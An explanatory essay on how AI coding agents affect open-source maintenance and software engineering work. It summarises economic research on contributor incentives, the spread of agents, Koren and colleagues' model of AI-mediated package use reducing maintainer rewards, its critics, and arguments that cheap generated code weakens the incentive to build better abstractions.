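# AI coding tools, software engineering jobs and the upkeep of open-source software

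## Why people maintain open-source software, and what AI coding tools changed

Open-source software is software that anyone may read, use, change and share under its licence. Examples include the Linux operating system, the Apache web server and the Perl programming language. Companies build products on such programs without paying for them. Each project depends on its maintainers, who decide what enters it and keep it working, often without pay. From 2025 on, AI systems that can write and test a whole change to a program spread quickly among programmers. These systems made code easy to produce, but people still have to spend time checking it, deciding whether a project should take it and looking after it for years. This affects both volunteers and salaried software engineers.

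### One bug, from report to release

Suppose a programmer at a shipping company uses a free package that calculates delivery dates, and the package fails on 29 February. She files an issue, which is a public bug report or request on the project's page. A maintainer reads it, tries to reproduce the failure and asks her for any missing details. The maintainer, the programmer or a stranger then writes the fix. An outsider who writes it copies the project's code, changes the copy and submits the change as a pull request (PR), a proposed change that a maintainer must review and then merge or reject. A project's merge rate is the share of pull requests it accepts. The project's automatic tests run, and the maintainer reads the change, considers whether it will break the package for anyone else, perhaps asks for a revision, and merges it. The shipping company gets the fix only when a maintainer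 publishes a new version and the company's programmers install it.

Anyone can report a bug or write a fix, but only maintainers can merge and release. Big projects divide this authority. FOSSlife quotes Mike Dolan of the Linux Foundation as saying that the maintainers of Linux's separate subsystems make nearly all decisions, while Linus Torvalds, who began the project, oversees the final release. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) describes how Apache's governing group voted on significant changes, which needed at least three votes in favour and no veto. The paper also explains why users care about maintainers' approval. A company that sells software is liable for it and the volunteers behind an open-source project are not, so a maintainer's acceptance serves as the certificate of quality.

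### Why people write code they give away

A programmer might spend an evening fixing open-source software, and everyone else gets the fix for free. Lerner and Tirole asked why skilled programmers do this. In their account, a programmer joins a project if the sum of its immediate payoff (present benefits minus present costs) and its delayed payoff (later benefits minus later costs) is positive. Her main cost is the time she could have spent on her job, research or degree.

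Some benefits are immediate. The repair may solve her own problem, as it does for the shipping programmer. Lerner and Tirole studied four projects. The founders of Apache, Perl and the e-mail program Sendmail had all run into problems in their day-to-day work, while Linux grew mainly out of curiosity. The work may also be more fun than what her employer assigns, but the economists doubted that enjoyment explains much, because programmers on a good commercial team can enjoy the same challenges.

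The delayed benefits are job offers, shares and venture capital for some people, and the esteem of other programmers for others. Lerner and Tirole treat both as one signalling incentive, because either way the programmer is showing an audience what she can do. The incentive is stronger the more visible the work is to that audience, the more her effort affects the result, and the more the result reveals about her talent. Open code strengthens it because an employer can see exactly what a contributor wrote, how hard the problem was and how cleverly she solved it, whereas outsiders can judge a closed program only by how it behaves. IBM and other companies hired Apache contributors, and the founders of Sun, Netscape and Red Hat had shown their talent in open source before they raised money. Lerner and Tirole caution that their account rests on a handful of successful projects, so it explains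 better why people join a thriving project than why so many others attract nobody.

The theory also predicts that volunteers will neglect documentation, easy interfaces and help for unskilled users, because this work doesn't impress other programmers. Operating systems and programming languages, whose audience is other programmers, draw contributors.

Companies take part for commercial reasons. Red Hat gives Linux away and sells support for it, so it earns more when Linux spreads. Other companies contribute their changes so that they don't have to maintain them alone. A company can keep its altered copy of an open-source program private, but then it must rework that copy whenever the original changes. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) summarises a Linux Foundation survey of 567 organisations, in which the average organisation kept 86 such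 copies and spent about 60 hours of labour on each per release cycle. If the project merges the change, the company no longer has to do this work. The upkeep passes to everyone who shares the project, though in practice the maintainers do much of it.

### A good that nobody has to buy

Economists call open-source software a public good because one person's use leaves no less for others and the licence lets anyone use it. Such goods tend to be in short supply. If the date bug wastes five minutes for each of 10,000 users, they lose more than 800 hours in total, and a programmer could fix it in one working day. But no single user loses enough time to justify a day's work, and each can hope that someone else will do it. Lerner and Tirole expected the same of companies, whose subsidies to open source would stay limited unless the beneficiaries formed a consortium. They also cite a model by the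 economist Justin Johnson in which having more potential developers does not always make a program more likely to be written, because each has more reason to wait for the others.

*The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, compares what users get from open-source code with what the code costs to write. It estimates that rewriting the most widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that uses them had to write its own version, the total would be $8.8 trillion, about 2,000 times as much. Wladawsky-Berger gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the second figure, depending on assumptions. Whitacre (2024) goes through the paper's reasoning in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*.

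Whitacre, who then worked for the software company Sentry, objects that companies would not each rewrite the same software if open source vanished. He argues that one company would rebuild each package and sell it to the rest, and he reads the paper's appendix as valuing that case at only $177 million. He is right that the trillions are not money that open source saves anyone, since that figure assumes thousands of companies would write the same program. The figure does reflect how many times the same code is reused in different places. He does not dispute the $4.15 billion. The disagreement doesn't matter much to a maintainer, because the software is free to use and only a small fraction of its value, whatever the total, comes back to the person who did the work.

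### From user to maintainer

The usual picture of an open-source community is an onion. *CROSS* (2024) places core developers, who write most of the code and oversee the design, at the centre. Around them are co-developers, whose changes the core developers review, and then further rings. This model describes a project at one moment but shows less about how any one person's involvement changes over time, and some occasional volunteers do not want to move inward.

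Most contributors do not join a project's core, the smallest group whose commits (recorded changes to the code) make up 80% of the total. Ouf, Mohamed and Guizani (2026), in *Do Good, Stay Longer?*, followed 92,721 contributors to 375 projects. In the typical conventional project, 57% contributed only once and about 5% reached the core within a year. Lerner and Tirole similarly reported in 2002 that more than three-quarters of nearly 13,000 contributors had contributed once. In projects with a social mission, such as software for health workers, Ouf and colleagues found that only 25% were one-time contributors.

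Newcomers most often became core contributors by getting a first pull request merged and then building a record in which maintainers had accepted at least two-thirds of their proposals. Those who started slowly and worked harder later reached the core in a median of 21 weeks, compared with 51 to 60 weeks for those who began with a burst of activity. This fits the idea that time spent learning a codebase helps newcomers advance, although patient people may differ in other ways too. At each stage, an existing maintainer had to read and judge the newcomer's work.

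Maintainers' work changes as they become central to a project. Torvalds soon wrote less code himself and spent his time assessing other people's and settling disputes. Grams (2021) reports in *Finding #6* how nearly 400 maintainers surveyed by Tidelift, a company that works with open-source maintainers, divided their time. New features and new code took 24%, reviewing contributions and answering users about 20%, bugs and conflicts 14%, and improving old code and managing technical debt (the future work created by shortcuts in code) 11%. Documentation, meetings and marketing took up much of the rest. Paid maintainers spent 21% of their time on new code, compared with 29% for volunteers, which Grams attributes to paid maintainers having bigger projects with more people to answer. Nadia Asparouhova, who writes about open source, describes how occasional "how do I" questions multiply as a project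 grows, until people who came to program end up providing user support.

Little of this is visible from outside. *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) estimates that roughly half of open-source activity is invisible, partly because the usual counting tools recognise only code as a contribution. Signalling is therefore a weak incentive for much of the work a project needs to survive. A clever new feature advertises its author's skill, but carefully refusing a bad pull request or patiently answering the same question for the fortieth time advertises almost nothing.

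Few people maintain open-source software, and most fit it around other commitments. The Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers* cites a count in which 136 developers wrote more than 80% of the lines added to 50 leading packages. It also cites surveys in which nearly three-quarters of respondents had full-time jobs.

### From code completion to coding agents

The first widely used AI coding tools, such as early versions of GitHub Copilot, completed a line or a block of code while the programmer typed, and the programmer chose which suggestions to use and where. A coding agent carries out a whole programming task over many steps, editing files and running tests itself. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, in pursuit of a given goal. The program around the model sends it the task, and the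 model responds with an action, such as searching the code or running the tests. The program carries out the action, asking the user's permission first if necessary, and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model reports that the task is complete. Given the text of the 29 February issue, an agent can find the faulty function, rewrite it, run the tests, correct what fails and open a pull request. Some users approve every action, but a user who lets the agent work without approval may send the project code that no human has read.

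Agents often leave traces in public code, so researchers can measure their spread in a way they never could with line completion. Robbes and colleagues looked for files that configure or instruct an agent and for commits that name one as author or co-author. In 128,018 projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, they found agents in 22% to 29% on 21 February 2026. The same team's *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) had estimated 15% to 19% for mid-October 2025. By the end of May 2026, the range had risen to 32% to 38%. The lower figure in each range counts only projects with a visible trace, while the higher one also includes an estimate of hidden agent use. Only about two-thirds of the projects with agent files also had commits that named an agent, so the researchers assume that commits miss a similar share of the agent-using projects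 without such files.

Agents are much more common in new projects. In *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), Robbes and colleagues examined 12,794 projects that began after August 2025 and found that 72% to 76% had adopted agents by early April 2026, compared with 26% to 33% of the older projects. Agents contributed to more than a fifth of commits in 41% of the newer adopting projects and 21% of the older ones.

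These percentages count projects where an agent left any trace, whether from one experiment or from writing nearly all the code. They could be too high because the newer sample included only projects that had already reached 100 commits and 5,000 lines, which agent-driven projects may do sooner, and many of its projects were themselves tools for AI agents. They could also be too low because some users may have switched off the label that identifies an agent's work. The median commit with no sign of AI added 10 lines in older projects and 29 in newer ones, a jump that the researchers find implausible for people working unaided. They suspect that unlabelled agents wrote a good part of this code.

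EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports figures from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's yearly review. AI agents opened 17% of pull requests on the site in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, when they opened 110 million, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that the total number of pull requests more than doubled in six months. They cover companies' projects as well as volunteers', so they don't directly measure the load on any one unpaid maintainer.

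In late 2026, the shipping programmer's agent may pick the date package, hit the failure and write around it without her ever learning the package's name. This is vibe coding, building software by instructing an AI agent, often without reading the code or knowing which packages it uses. In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) distinguish direct use, where people read a package's documentation and deal with its project, from AI-mediated use, where the agent does this for them. They argue that AI-mediated use deprives maintainers of engagement, meaning the documentation visits, questions, bug reports and recognition through which many of them earn money or standing. This raises the question of who will still earn enough from software to keep writing and maintaining it. Displacement, the loss of jobs, hours or hiring because a tool does work that employers used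 to pay people to do, raises the same question for salaried engineers.

Her agent may instead send the project a pull request, which somebody then has to read. When code is fast to write, human checking limits output, which programmers call a review bottleneck. AI slop, meaning low-value AI-generated contributions that take more effort to assess than they are worth, makes the bottleneck worse. It is unclear who will do the checking, and on whose time. If every company can have an agent patch its own copy for next to nothing, the fault may stay in the shared package, as a clumsy procedure may stay in an office where software makes it bearable. It is also unclear which faults anyone will still bother to fix at the source.

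## The case that AI coding starves open source of its rewards

Koren and colleagues built a mathematical model of what happens to open source when most users let an AI agent handle their packages. Their paper appeared in January 2026, and the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, issued it as a discussion paper in February. Its title is a stronger claim than its main theorem, which applies only if maintainers get all their rewards from people who deal with the project directly.

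The model adapts the economics of international trade, in which firms make goods of differing quality and compete for the same customers. In *After the vibe-code revolution, who's going to pick up the garbage*, Koren told the Financial Times journalist Learner that open source may involve little money, but "every developer wants their package to be popular". Before he worked in newsrooms, Learner released a free tool that traces the downstream paths of rivers, and he credits its success with getting him his job.

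### Users and developers before AI

Each user in the model needs a package and picks the one she values most. She values a package at ν × q × u. Here q is the package's quality, u is a multiplier for how productively people can use software in general (it equals 1 until AI arrives), and ν is her personal taste, a random number that differs for every user and package. Because tastes differ, people don't all crowd onto the best package. The share of users who choose a package of quality q is

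q^σ / (mₛ × q̄^σ)

where mₛ is the number of packages that developers have shared and q̄ is their average quality, calculated so that better packages weigh more. The exponent σ (sigma) measures how readily users swap one package for another. Koren and colleagues set it at 1.5, so a package twice as good as its rival attracts 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as many users.

User welfare, the value that users as a whole get from software, is

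U = q̄ × u × mₛ^(1/σ)

Variety raises welfare because users with more packages to choose from are more likely to find one that suits them. The lower σ is, the more they lose when a package goes unreleased.

A developer first pays Φ (phi) to build a project, without knowing how good it will be. She then learns its quality, which is at least 1. The chance that it exceeds any number x is x^(−γ). If γ (gamma) is 3, one project in eight is more than twice as good as the minimum, and one in a thousand is more than ten times as good. Last, she decides whether to share it. Sharing costs her a fixed amount τ (tau) to package and release the code, and earns her π for each user, in money, reputation and job prospects combined.

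Better packages draw more users, so a developer shares a project only if its quality is above a cutoff q₀, where the reward just covers τ, the cost of sharing. A project of quality q earns τ × (q/q₀)^σ. With σ at about 1.5, a project of twice the cutoff quality earns 2.8 times what it cost to share.

Developers keep starting projects until the reward they can expect, after paying for sharing, only just repays Φ. Call the number of projects started m. Solving these conditions together gives the number of packages that reach the public:

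mₛ = π / (τ × Λ^σ), where Λ = (γ/(γ − σ))^(1/σ)

Λ (lambda) is a constant, the ratio of average quality to the cutoff, and is about 1.6 with these numbers. The formula does not contain m. If more developers start projects, they compete harder for users and the cutoff rises, so there are more projects but a smaller fraction of them pass it. The two effects cancel exactly because of the assumed distribution of quality. Once γ and σ are fixed, only the reward per user and the cost of sharing can change the number of shared packages.

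Software is also an input to more software. The cost of building a project is

Φ = κ^(1−β) × U^(−β)

where κ (kappa) is the cost of the developer's own labour and β (beta) is the part that existing software plays in making new software, which the authors put at one third. The U here is the same one that users enjoy, because developers build on packages too. A richer stock of packages makes the next one cheaper to build, which draws in more developers, which enriches the stock further.

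Even without AI, this economy produces too few packages, because a developer collects π from a user who gains far more. Koren and colleagues put the cost of development at roughly 0.1% of the value users receive, which fits the gap between cost and value that Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou found.

### What changes when an agent does the reading

With AI available, a user who has chosen a package also chooses how to use it. Direct use of a package of quality q gives her a productivity of q, and AI-mediated use gives her ζq. The symbol ζ (zeta) measures how good the AI is. At 1 it is exactly as productive as dealing with the package herself. Users again differ in taste, and θ (theta) measures how readily they switch between the two ways of using the same package. The AI-mediated share of use is then

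v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

At ζ = 1, AI's share of use is one half. With θ = 3, an AI that makes a package about a third more productive to use (ζ = 1.33) accounts for 70% of all use (v = 0.7). The option of using AI is also valuable in itself and raises the multiplier u from 1 to (1 − v)^(−1/θ), which is 1.49 at these values.

Koren and colleagues separate two stages. In the short run, developers build with AI while users go on reading documentation and visiting projects. The reward per user doesn't change, but packages become easier to build on, so Φ falls. In the long run the users switch as well. Under what the authors call the traditional business model, only direct users bring any reward:

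π = π̄ × (1 − v)

Here π̄ (pi-bar) is the reward per user before AI. At v = 0.7, the average reward per user is 30% of that.

The table gives the two theorems and their results for v = 0.7, θ = 3, σ = 1.5, β = 1/3 and γ = 3. Here η (eta) is 1 − β/γ, which equals 8/9 for these values. Every figure is relative to the same economy without AI.

| | Short run: formula | Short run: result | Long run: formula | Long run: result |
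|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects started (m) | (1−v)^(−β/(θη)) | 116% | (1−v)^(1 + β(1/σ−1/θ)/η) | 26% |
| Shared packages (mₛ) | 1 | 100% | 1−v | 30% |
| Average quality (q̄) | (1−v)^(−β/(θγη)) | 105% | (1−v)^(β(1/σ−1/θ)/(γη)) | 95% |
| User welfare (U) | same as quality | 105% | (1−v)^((1/σ−1/θ)(1+β/(γη))) | 64% |

For the first row, the short-run exponent is −(1/3)/(3 × 8/9) = −0.125, and 0.3^(−0.125) is 1.16. The long-run exponent is 1 + (1/3)(2/3 − 1/3)/(8/9) = 1.125, and 0.3^1.125 is 0.26.

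In the short run, developers start 16% more projects but share no more than before, so more programs stay on their authors' machines and attract no users. Koren and colleagues link this to complaints about AI slop in public repositories.

Nearly all of the long-run loss comes from having fewer packages. The average package is only 5% worse, and AI makes each one 49% more useful, but having 30% as many to choose from multiplies welfare by 0.45. Together, the three effects multiply welfare by 0.64. Because developers commit to a project before they know how good it will be, the number of outstanding projects also falls along with the number started, to about a quarter of its former level.

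### Why cheaper code does not make up the loss

AI lowers the cost of building open-source projects, which encourages new ones, but it also lowers the reward, which discourages them. At v = 0.7 it makes existing software 1.49 times as productive, but existing software accounts for only a third of the work in the model, so the cost of building falls by 12% (1.49^(−1/3) = 0.88). The reward falls by 70%. The number of projects started also responds more strongly to reward than to productivity. It drops by 1.25% when the reward per user falls by 1%, but grows by only 0.375% when productivity rises by 1%. The feedback between packages that made open source grow so quickly then works in reverse, because each missing package makes the next one more expensive to build.

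The weak spot in this comparison is the assumption that AI does not change κ, the cost of the developer's own labour. Koren and colleagues justify this by assuming that people still design the software, make product decisions and oversee the work. That was reasonable for line completion, but a coding agent saves labour directly, and the model omits this saving.

In the paper's model, the number of projects started rises by 0.75% for every 1% cut in labour cost. At v = 0.7, labour per project would have to fall to about a sixth of what it was for that number to recover fully. With the paper's parameters, user welfare would then recover fully too. The number of shared packages would stay at 30% of its old level, because κ does not appear in the formula for mₛ. Users would have fewer packages, but their average quality would be higher. The field experiments behind the paper's calibration found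 productivity gains of 26% to 56%, far short of sixfold, but they tested tools that predate coding agents.

### What AI-mediated users would have to contribute

Suppose maintainers could earn something from AI-mediated use, or from sources that have nothing to do with use. How far could the reward per user fall before developers started fewer projects than they did without AI? The number of projects started rises and falls with

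u^β × π^(1 + β/σ − β/γ)

For entry to hold up, the gain from u has to offset the loss from π. Substituting u = (1 − v)^(−1/θ) and solving for the reward gives the bound

π/π̄ ≥ (1 − v)^ω, where ω = (1/θ) / (1/β + 1/σ − 1/γ)

With the same numbers, ω (omega) is (1/3)/(3 + 2/3 − 1/3) = 0.1, and 0.3^0.1 is 0.89. The reward per user can therefore fall by about 11%, but under the traditional business model it falls by 70%.

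Koren and colleagues turn this into a requirement on business models by splitting the reward. A share α (alpha) doesn't depend on how people use the package, as with a foundation grant or a salary. The rest does, and an AI-mediated user brings in less of it than a direct user, by a fraction ρ (rho). The reward per user is then

π/π̄ = 1 − (1 − α) × ρ × v

If all of the maintainer's reward depends on use (α = 0), ρ can be at most 0.11/0.7, or about 0.16, so each AI-mediated user must bring the maintainer at least 84% of what a direct user does. If AI-mediated users bring nothing, at least 84% of the reward must come from sources unconnected with use. According to the paper, company and foundation money, though substantial, falls well short of that in many parts of open source.

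The paper concludes that AI companies should pay maintainers, as a music-streaming service shares subscription income among artists according to what people play. Coding agents already record which packages they load, and the companies already meter the agents' use, so a "Spotify for open source" could pass part of each subscription to the maintainers of the packages used. In the model, such payments push ρ towards zero. The paper also recommends grants and sponsorship, which raise the share α, along with enterprise licences and paid services.

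The proposal is better suited to replacing the money in π than the other rewards. A monthly payment from an AI company wouldn't have brought Learner's river tool to his editors' attention. The scheme would have to pay enough to make up for lost recognition as well as lost sales.

The 84% threshold is also easy to misread, because it protects the number of new projects and says nothing about how well off users are. In the same equations, user welfare rises and falls with u × π^(1/σ), so users do at least as well as before AI provided that

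π/π̄ ≥ (1 − v)^(σ/θ)

At v = 0.7 the right-hand side is 0.55, so the reward per user could fall by 45% before users were worse off than in a world without AI. AI-mediated users would then have to yield about 35% of what direct users do. If they yielded the full 84%, users would be about 44% better off than without AI. The paper's conclusion includes a version of this lower threshold, in which quality declines once ρ exceeds σ/θ, which is one half here. That ratio is exact only while AI-mediated use is rare, and at v = 0.7 the condition holds for ρ up to 0.65. A revenue-sharing scheme that fell far short of its target could therefore still leave users better off, though fewer developers would start projects.

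### What the result depends on

Users lose only if θ is larger than σ. The number of shared packages falls to 30% either way. But the AI option raises welfare by a factor of (1 − v)^(−1/θ) and the loss of variety lowers it by a factor of (1 − v)^(1/σ), so the two effects cancel if θ equals σ. If θ is smaller, users gain even though maintainers earn nothing from AI-mediated use.

Koren and colleagues argue that θ should be larger than σ because two ways of using one package deliver the same function, while two packages usually don't. That is plausible, but their estimate of σ comes from Clements and Ohashi's 2005 work on how the variety of video games affected demand for consoles, since nobody had measured it for open-source packages. They treat the estimate, 1.5, as an upper bound, arguing that packages replace one another less easily than games do. That seems right for large frameworks but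 doubtful for small utilities, because a programmer can often swap one date library for another in an afternoon, and an agent can do it faster or write the function from scratch.

The paper's estimate that γ is about twice σ comes from the spread of stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub. If σ is 2.5 and γ is 5, with everything else unchanged, long-run welfare is 92% of its old level instead of 64%. If σ is 1.2 and γ is 2.4, it's about 50%.

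The estimate of θ is also uncertain. AI-mediated use spread within about two years, and Koren and colleagues take this as a sign that users switch readily, which means a high θ. It could equally mean that the AI became very good, which means a high ζ. They acknowledge that the two explanations have sharply different consequences, because a very good AI raises productivity more for the same share of use. At v = 0.7, users break even if AI makes software about 2.2 times as productive to use, but the calibration implies 1.49 times.

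There is some evidence on the model's prediction that the number of shared packages will stay level while only developers use AI, then fall as users adopt it too. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) counted new packages on four public registries, the sites programmers install packages from. On PyPI, the Python registry, the yearly growth in new packages was 26% before ChatGPT, 1% between December 2022 and January 2025, and 23% after coding agents arrived in February 2025. On crates.io, the Rust registry, the figures were 39%, 19% and 123%. The acceleration remained when the researchers left out PyPI projects with no second release within 90 days. They don't attribute it to agents, because spam, registry rules and changes in who programs could all have contributed, and the best-fitting date for the turning point differs between registries.

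The registry data count against the short-run theorem but can't refute the long-run one, because new packages may still dwindle once more users switch. The most likely reason for the short-run mismatch is that Koren and colleagues hold τ, the cost of sharing a package, fixed. Sharing has probably become much easier, since an agent can write the documentation and configuration files and publish the result. In their equations, halving τ doubles the number of shared packages and lowers average quality by about 18%. It also makes users about 30% better off, because the model leaves out the effort of searching through poor packages to find a good one. The model also omits the time a maintainer spends on other people's pull requests, which would work like a rise in τ.

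A second test, *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software* (Batikas, 2026), compared engagement with the Python and R versions of 1,351 software packages. GitHub Copilot fully supported Python and did not support R, a language for statistics. The study covered 36 months around October 2021, when access to Copilot jumped from fewer than 5,000 people to about 100,000. Relative to their R versions, the Python packages gained 10.3% in downloads and 2.6% in forks, which are copies that other programmers make to change the code.

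Forking is a form of engagement, so Copilot, an early tool, brought maintainers slightly more engagement. But its users still decided what to install, whereas the model concerns people who leave that decision to an agent. Learner reports that in experiments by Koren's team with six coding models, the packages the models often recommended gained downloads without a matching gain in engagement.

Batikas also found that new dependencies (projects declaring that they build on a package) were concentrated on the packages that other projects already used most. The loss of variety was equivalent to 28 packages out of 961. When he had Copilot-class models complete real import statements, the lines that load a package, they suggested packages from the most-used quarter 2.33 times as often. In Koren and colleagues' model, an AI-mediated user still picks her package by quality and taste. If AI models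 favour packages that are already popular, a good new package can fail to find users for a reason the equations leave out, and its developer has even less reason to share it. Established packages would do better than Koren and colleagues' model implies.

Koren and colleagues list other omissions. They leave out teams, but say that large teams reduce the damage only slightly. They treat packages as differing only in quality, although a popular application has many more direct readers to lose than an obscure component that thousands of programs depend on. They also leave out companies that sell the same software to many clients and can charge for access regardless of how the clients use it.

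The model also leaves out upkeep. A developer pays once to build a package and once to share it, and never has to fix a bug in year five. The equations compare two settled states of the economy and don't describe the years in between, when existing packages stay available whether or not anyone gains from looking after them. Koren told the news site 404 Media that nobody can "freeze the current state of OSS" (open-source software) and go on living off it, a remark repeated in SlashGear's *Looks Like Vibe Coding Is Just As Problematic As Everyone Thought*. Old packages fail as the systems around them change, and the date package will have to handle another 29 February. The model can't be used to estimate how soon neglect would show.

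### Is open source a business model?

Whitacre (2026), in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, accepts the economists' mechanism but not the claim in their title. He agrees that agents don't notice advertisements in documentation and that this hurt Tailwind Labs, the company behind a popular web-design toolkit. But he distinguishes the company's failing way of paying for an open-source project from the project itself. He calls open source a community-based way of developing software, closer to exchanging gifts than to a market. He therefore prefers to say that companies like Tailwind Labs "subsidize" a project, whereas the economists write of sustaining it.

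Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, similarly distinguishes people who open their code to build a company or a product, those who want to look like a contributor, and those who do it for the love of it, expecting nothing back. He thinks AI mostly threatens those building companies. Anyone could always copy their code, so in his view they were instead selling trust in code that a customer can read and repair, a community, a hosted version that the customer doesn't have to run, and the knowledge of people who had spent years on the problem. Some of this income would survive if programmers used the software through AI tools, since a customer pays for hosting whether or not its programmers read the documentation, but someone at that company still has to find out that the hosted version exists.

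Koren and colleagues partly answer this, because they intend π to cover more than sales. They ask readers to interpret engagement broadly enough to include being discovered by other developers and being offered jobs, which a volunteer with nothing to sell can also lose. Their definition doesn't cover the reward a programmer gets from fixing a package that broke her own work, or from enjoying the problem. She gets that reward even if nobody else installs the fix.

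Whitacre and Bleasel are in effect claiming that the model's α is large. If developers get nothing from AI-mediated users and v is 0.7, an α of about 35% is enough to leave users no worse off, but it takes 84% to keep the number of new projects from falling. With an α of 50%, developers would start about two thirds as many projects as before and share 65% as many packages, and users would be about 14% better off. Nobody has measured α for open source as a whole. Wanting to fix one's own problem explains why someone first releases a package better than it explains why they would spend ten years answering strangers, which is closer to what a maintainer does.

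Whitacre's main counterexample is OpenClaw, a project that Peter Steinberger built largely with AI and released under a licence that lets anyone use it. Within three months it was the 14th most popular project on GitHub by stars, ahead of the official copy of Linux, and Steinberger was handing it to a foundation instead of selling it. OpenClaw shows that AI can help one person produce a hit, which the short-run theorem also implies. But its fans deal with the project directly, by starring it and attending its meetups, so its author still gets the reward that Koren and colleagues expect to disappear. A small library that AI agents install without their users noticing would be a better test.

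The two sides are closer on money than their titles suggest. Whitacre also wants new ways of paying maintainers, and sees three: selling related products, social pressure on companies to give, and taxes. He has a stake in the second, because he helps to run two of the giving schemes he recommends. A couple of years earlier, he had himself proposed something like the Spotify plan, with a line for open source on the invoices of large cloud providers. He learned from talking to a couple of candidate companies how hard it is to obtain the "coordination and will" that Koren and colleagues describe as all that is missing. He adds that musicians don't love Spotify, and he quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto's doubt that companies will ever pay an amount people accept as enough "unless it is forced, taxed".

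## The case that cheap code keeps wasteful processes alive

Paying maintainers would keep them at work, but it wouldn't determine which faults they fix. People mostly fix what annoys them, as the founders of Apache, Perl and Sendmail did. Several programmers argue that AI coding tools remove the annoyance but not its cause. An agent will write the same forty lines for the twentieth time, cope with a confusing interface or fill in a pointless form, so the person who would once have fixed the problem never gets fed up enough to do it.

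### How tedium leads to better tools

Programmers have a rule, "don't repeat yourself". If twelve parts of a program each contain a copy of the same calculation, whoever corrects it has to find all twelve and will probably miss one. The solution is an abstraction, a single function or library that does the calculation for every part that needs it. Designing one takes more thought than copying the old code, so someone has to want it enough to make the effort.

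Bryan Cantrill's *The peril of laziness lost* (2026) explains where that motivation comes from. Cantrill, an engineer at the computer maker Oxide, starts with the idea from Larry Wall, the creator of Perl, that laziness is one of a programmer's three virtues. Lazy programmers think hard now to save work later, both for themselves and for everyone who uses the result. In Cantrill's view, people build clean abstractions partly because their time is finite and they don't want to waste it on clumsy ones. A large language model has no such limit and will keep adding code. He points to the investor Garry Tan, who boasted of producing 37,000 lines a day with AI. Another engineer inspected Tan's website and found that a single page load included eight versions of the same logo, one of them an empty file. Cantrill grants that these faults are fixable but worries that nothing in this way of working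 discourages them.

In May 2025 the programmer Itamar Turner-Trauring, who posts as itamarst, made this argument with a thought experiment. C programmers request memory with an instruction called malloc and release it with another called free. The work is repetitive, and mistakes crash programs. Languages with garbage collection reclaim memory automatically. He imagined AI assistants arriving while everyone still managed memory by hand. Early users would have marvelled at how much malloc and free they no longer had to type, and perhaps nobody would have created garbage-collected languages. Yet garbage collection is much better than generated memory code, he argued, because the programs are shorter and contain no generated memory code that is sometimes wrong.

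But Lisp had garbage collection by about 1960, more than a decade before C appeared, and C programmers still managed memory by hand for decades. Although a few people were enough to invent garbage collection, it probably took widespread frustration to get everyone else to switch. AI assistants would therefore more plausibly have delayed the switch than the invention.

In a July 2026 exchange among developers of GHC, the main Haskell compiler, Harendra Kumar said that programmers who can hold a lot of detail in their heads often see no need for better abstractions. Programmers who can't do this, he said, build abstractions because they fear they won't understand their own code later. He welcomed AI because it could hold the detail for them. Wolfgang Jeltsch (2026) asked whether those programmers would then care less about abstractions, since they would have largely lost the incentive Kumar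 described.

In *AI's Trap*, Dayvster describes how this happens on an ordinary working day. A programmer with a deadline prompts an assistant until the code works, then notices that it has changed 32 files, most of them new. She means to tidy up later, but there is always something more urgent. Programmers put off tidying long before AI, but they had to work in the messy code themselves. Now they can ask an assistant to explain, document and extend it.

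An essay on the website of htmx, a tool for building web pages, raises a different concern about easily generated code. It argues that understanding code now takes more effort, because someone has to read generated code afterwards to understand it at all. It recommends a "subtractive" engineer, who takes pride in the code she removes or keeps out. This advice is about complexity and doesn't depend on the claim that tedium drove reform in the past.

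*The Tower Keeps Rising* (Ronacher, 2026) comes closer. Armin Ronacher, who created the Flask web framework, recalls that changing a colleague's code used to mean reading it and asking questions, which showed both of them whether they still understood the system. He writes that agents feel none of that pain, "and a useful signal is gone". That signal concerns shared understanding more than repetitive chores. In the slides for a talk, *The Friction Is Your Judgment*, Ronacher and Poncela (2026) accept that some friction is waste and recommend more of it only around taste and decisions.

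### When a reform pays

None of these writers does the sum that their argument implies. Let h be the hours a month that a chore takes, T the number of months it will go on, and R the hours needed to remove its cause. Reform pays when

h × T > R

AI can lower both h, the hours a chore takes each month, and R, the hours needed for the reform that would remove it. It weakens the case for reform when it cuts h by a larger proportion than R. In an invented example, a chore takes a programmer 5 hours a month, the system will last another 24 months, and the reform takes 60 hours. The reform saves 60 hours overall, because the chore would otherwise take 120. If AI cut the chore to less than 2.5 hours a month and the reform still took 60 hours, the reform would take more time than it saved.

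| Case | h (hours a month) | h × T (hours) | R (hours) | Does reform pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 120 | 60 | Yes |
| AI does most of the chore | 1 | 24 | 60 | No |
| AI also halves the cost of reform | 1 | 24 | 30 | No |
| AI cuts the cost of reform to a quarter | 1 | 24 | 15 | Yes |
| AI does most of the chore, and colleagues spend 2 hours a month on review: for the programmer | 1 | 24 | 60 | No |
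| The same case: for everyone | 3 | 72 | 60 | Yes |

Once the chore is down to 1 hour a month, the programmer has reason to act only if R falls below 24 hours, a cut of more than 60%.

In the second row, she is better off with AI even though the waste remains. Without AI, her best choice was to spend 60 hours on the reform, but now she can leave the chore in place and spend only 24. A manager who told her to fix it anyway would be wasting her time. To show that this is a loss, one would have to find a harm that the calculation leaves out.

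One such loss falls on people who would have shared the reform. Suppose ten companies have the same chore. Without AI, one of them finds it worth 60 hours to write a proper library and releases it, and the other nine have to do little more than install it. With AI, the chore takes each company only 24 hours, so none writes the library, and together they spend 240 hours on a problem that 60 would have solved. The same public-good problem already leaves small bugs unfixed, and AI makes it worse because fewer repairs are worth any single user's time.

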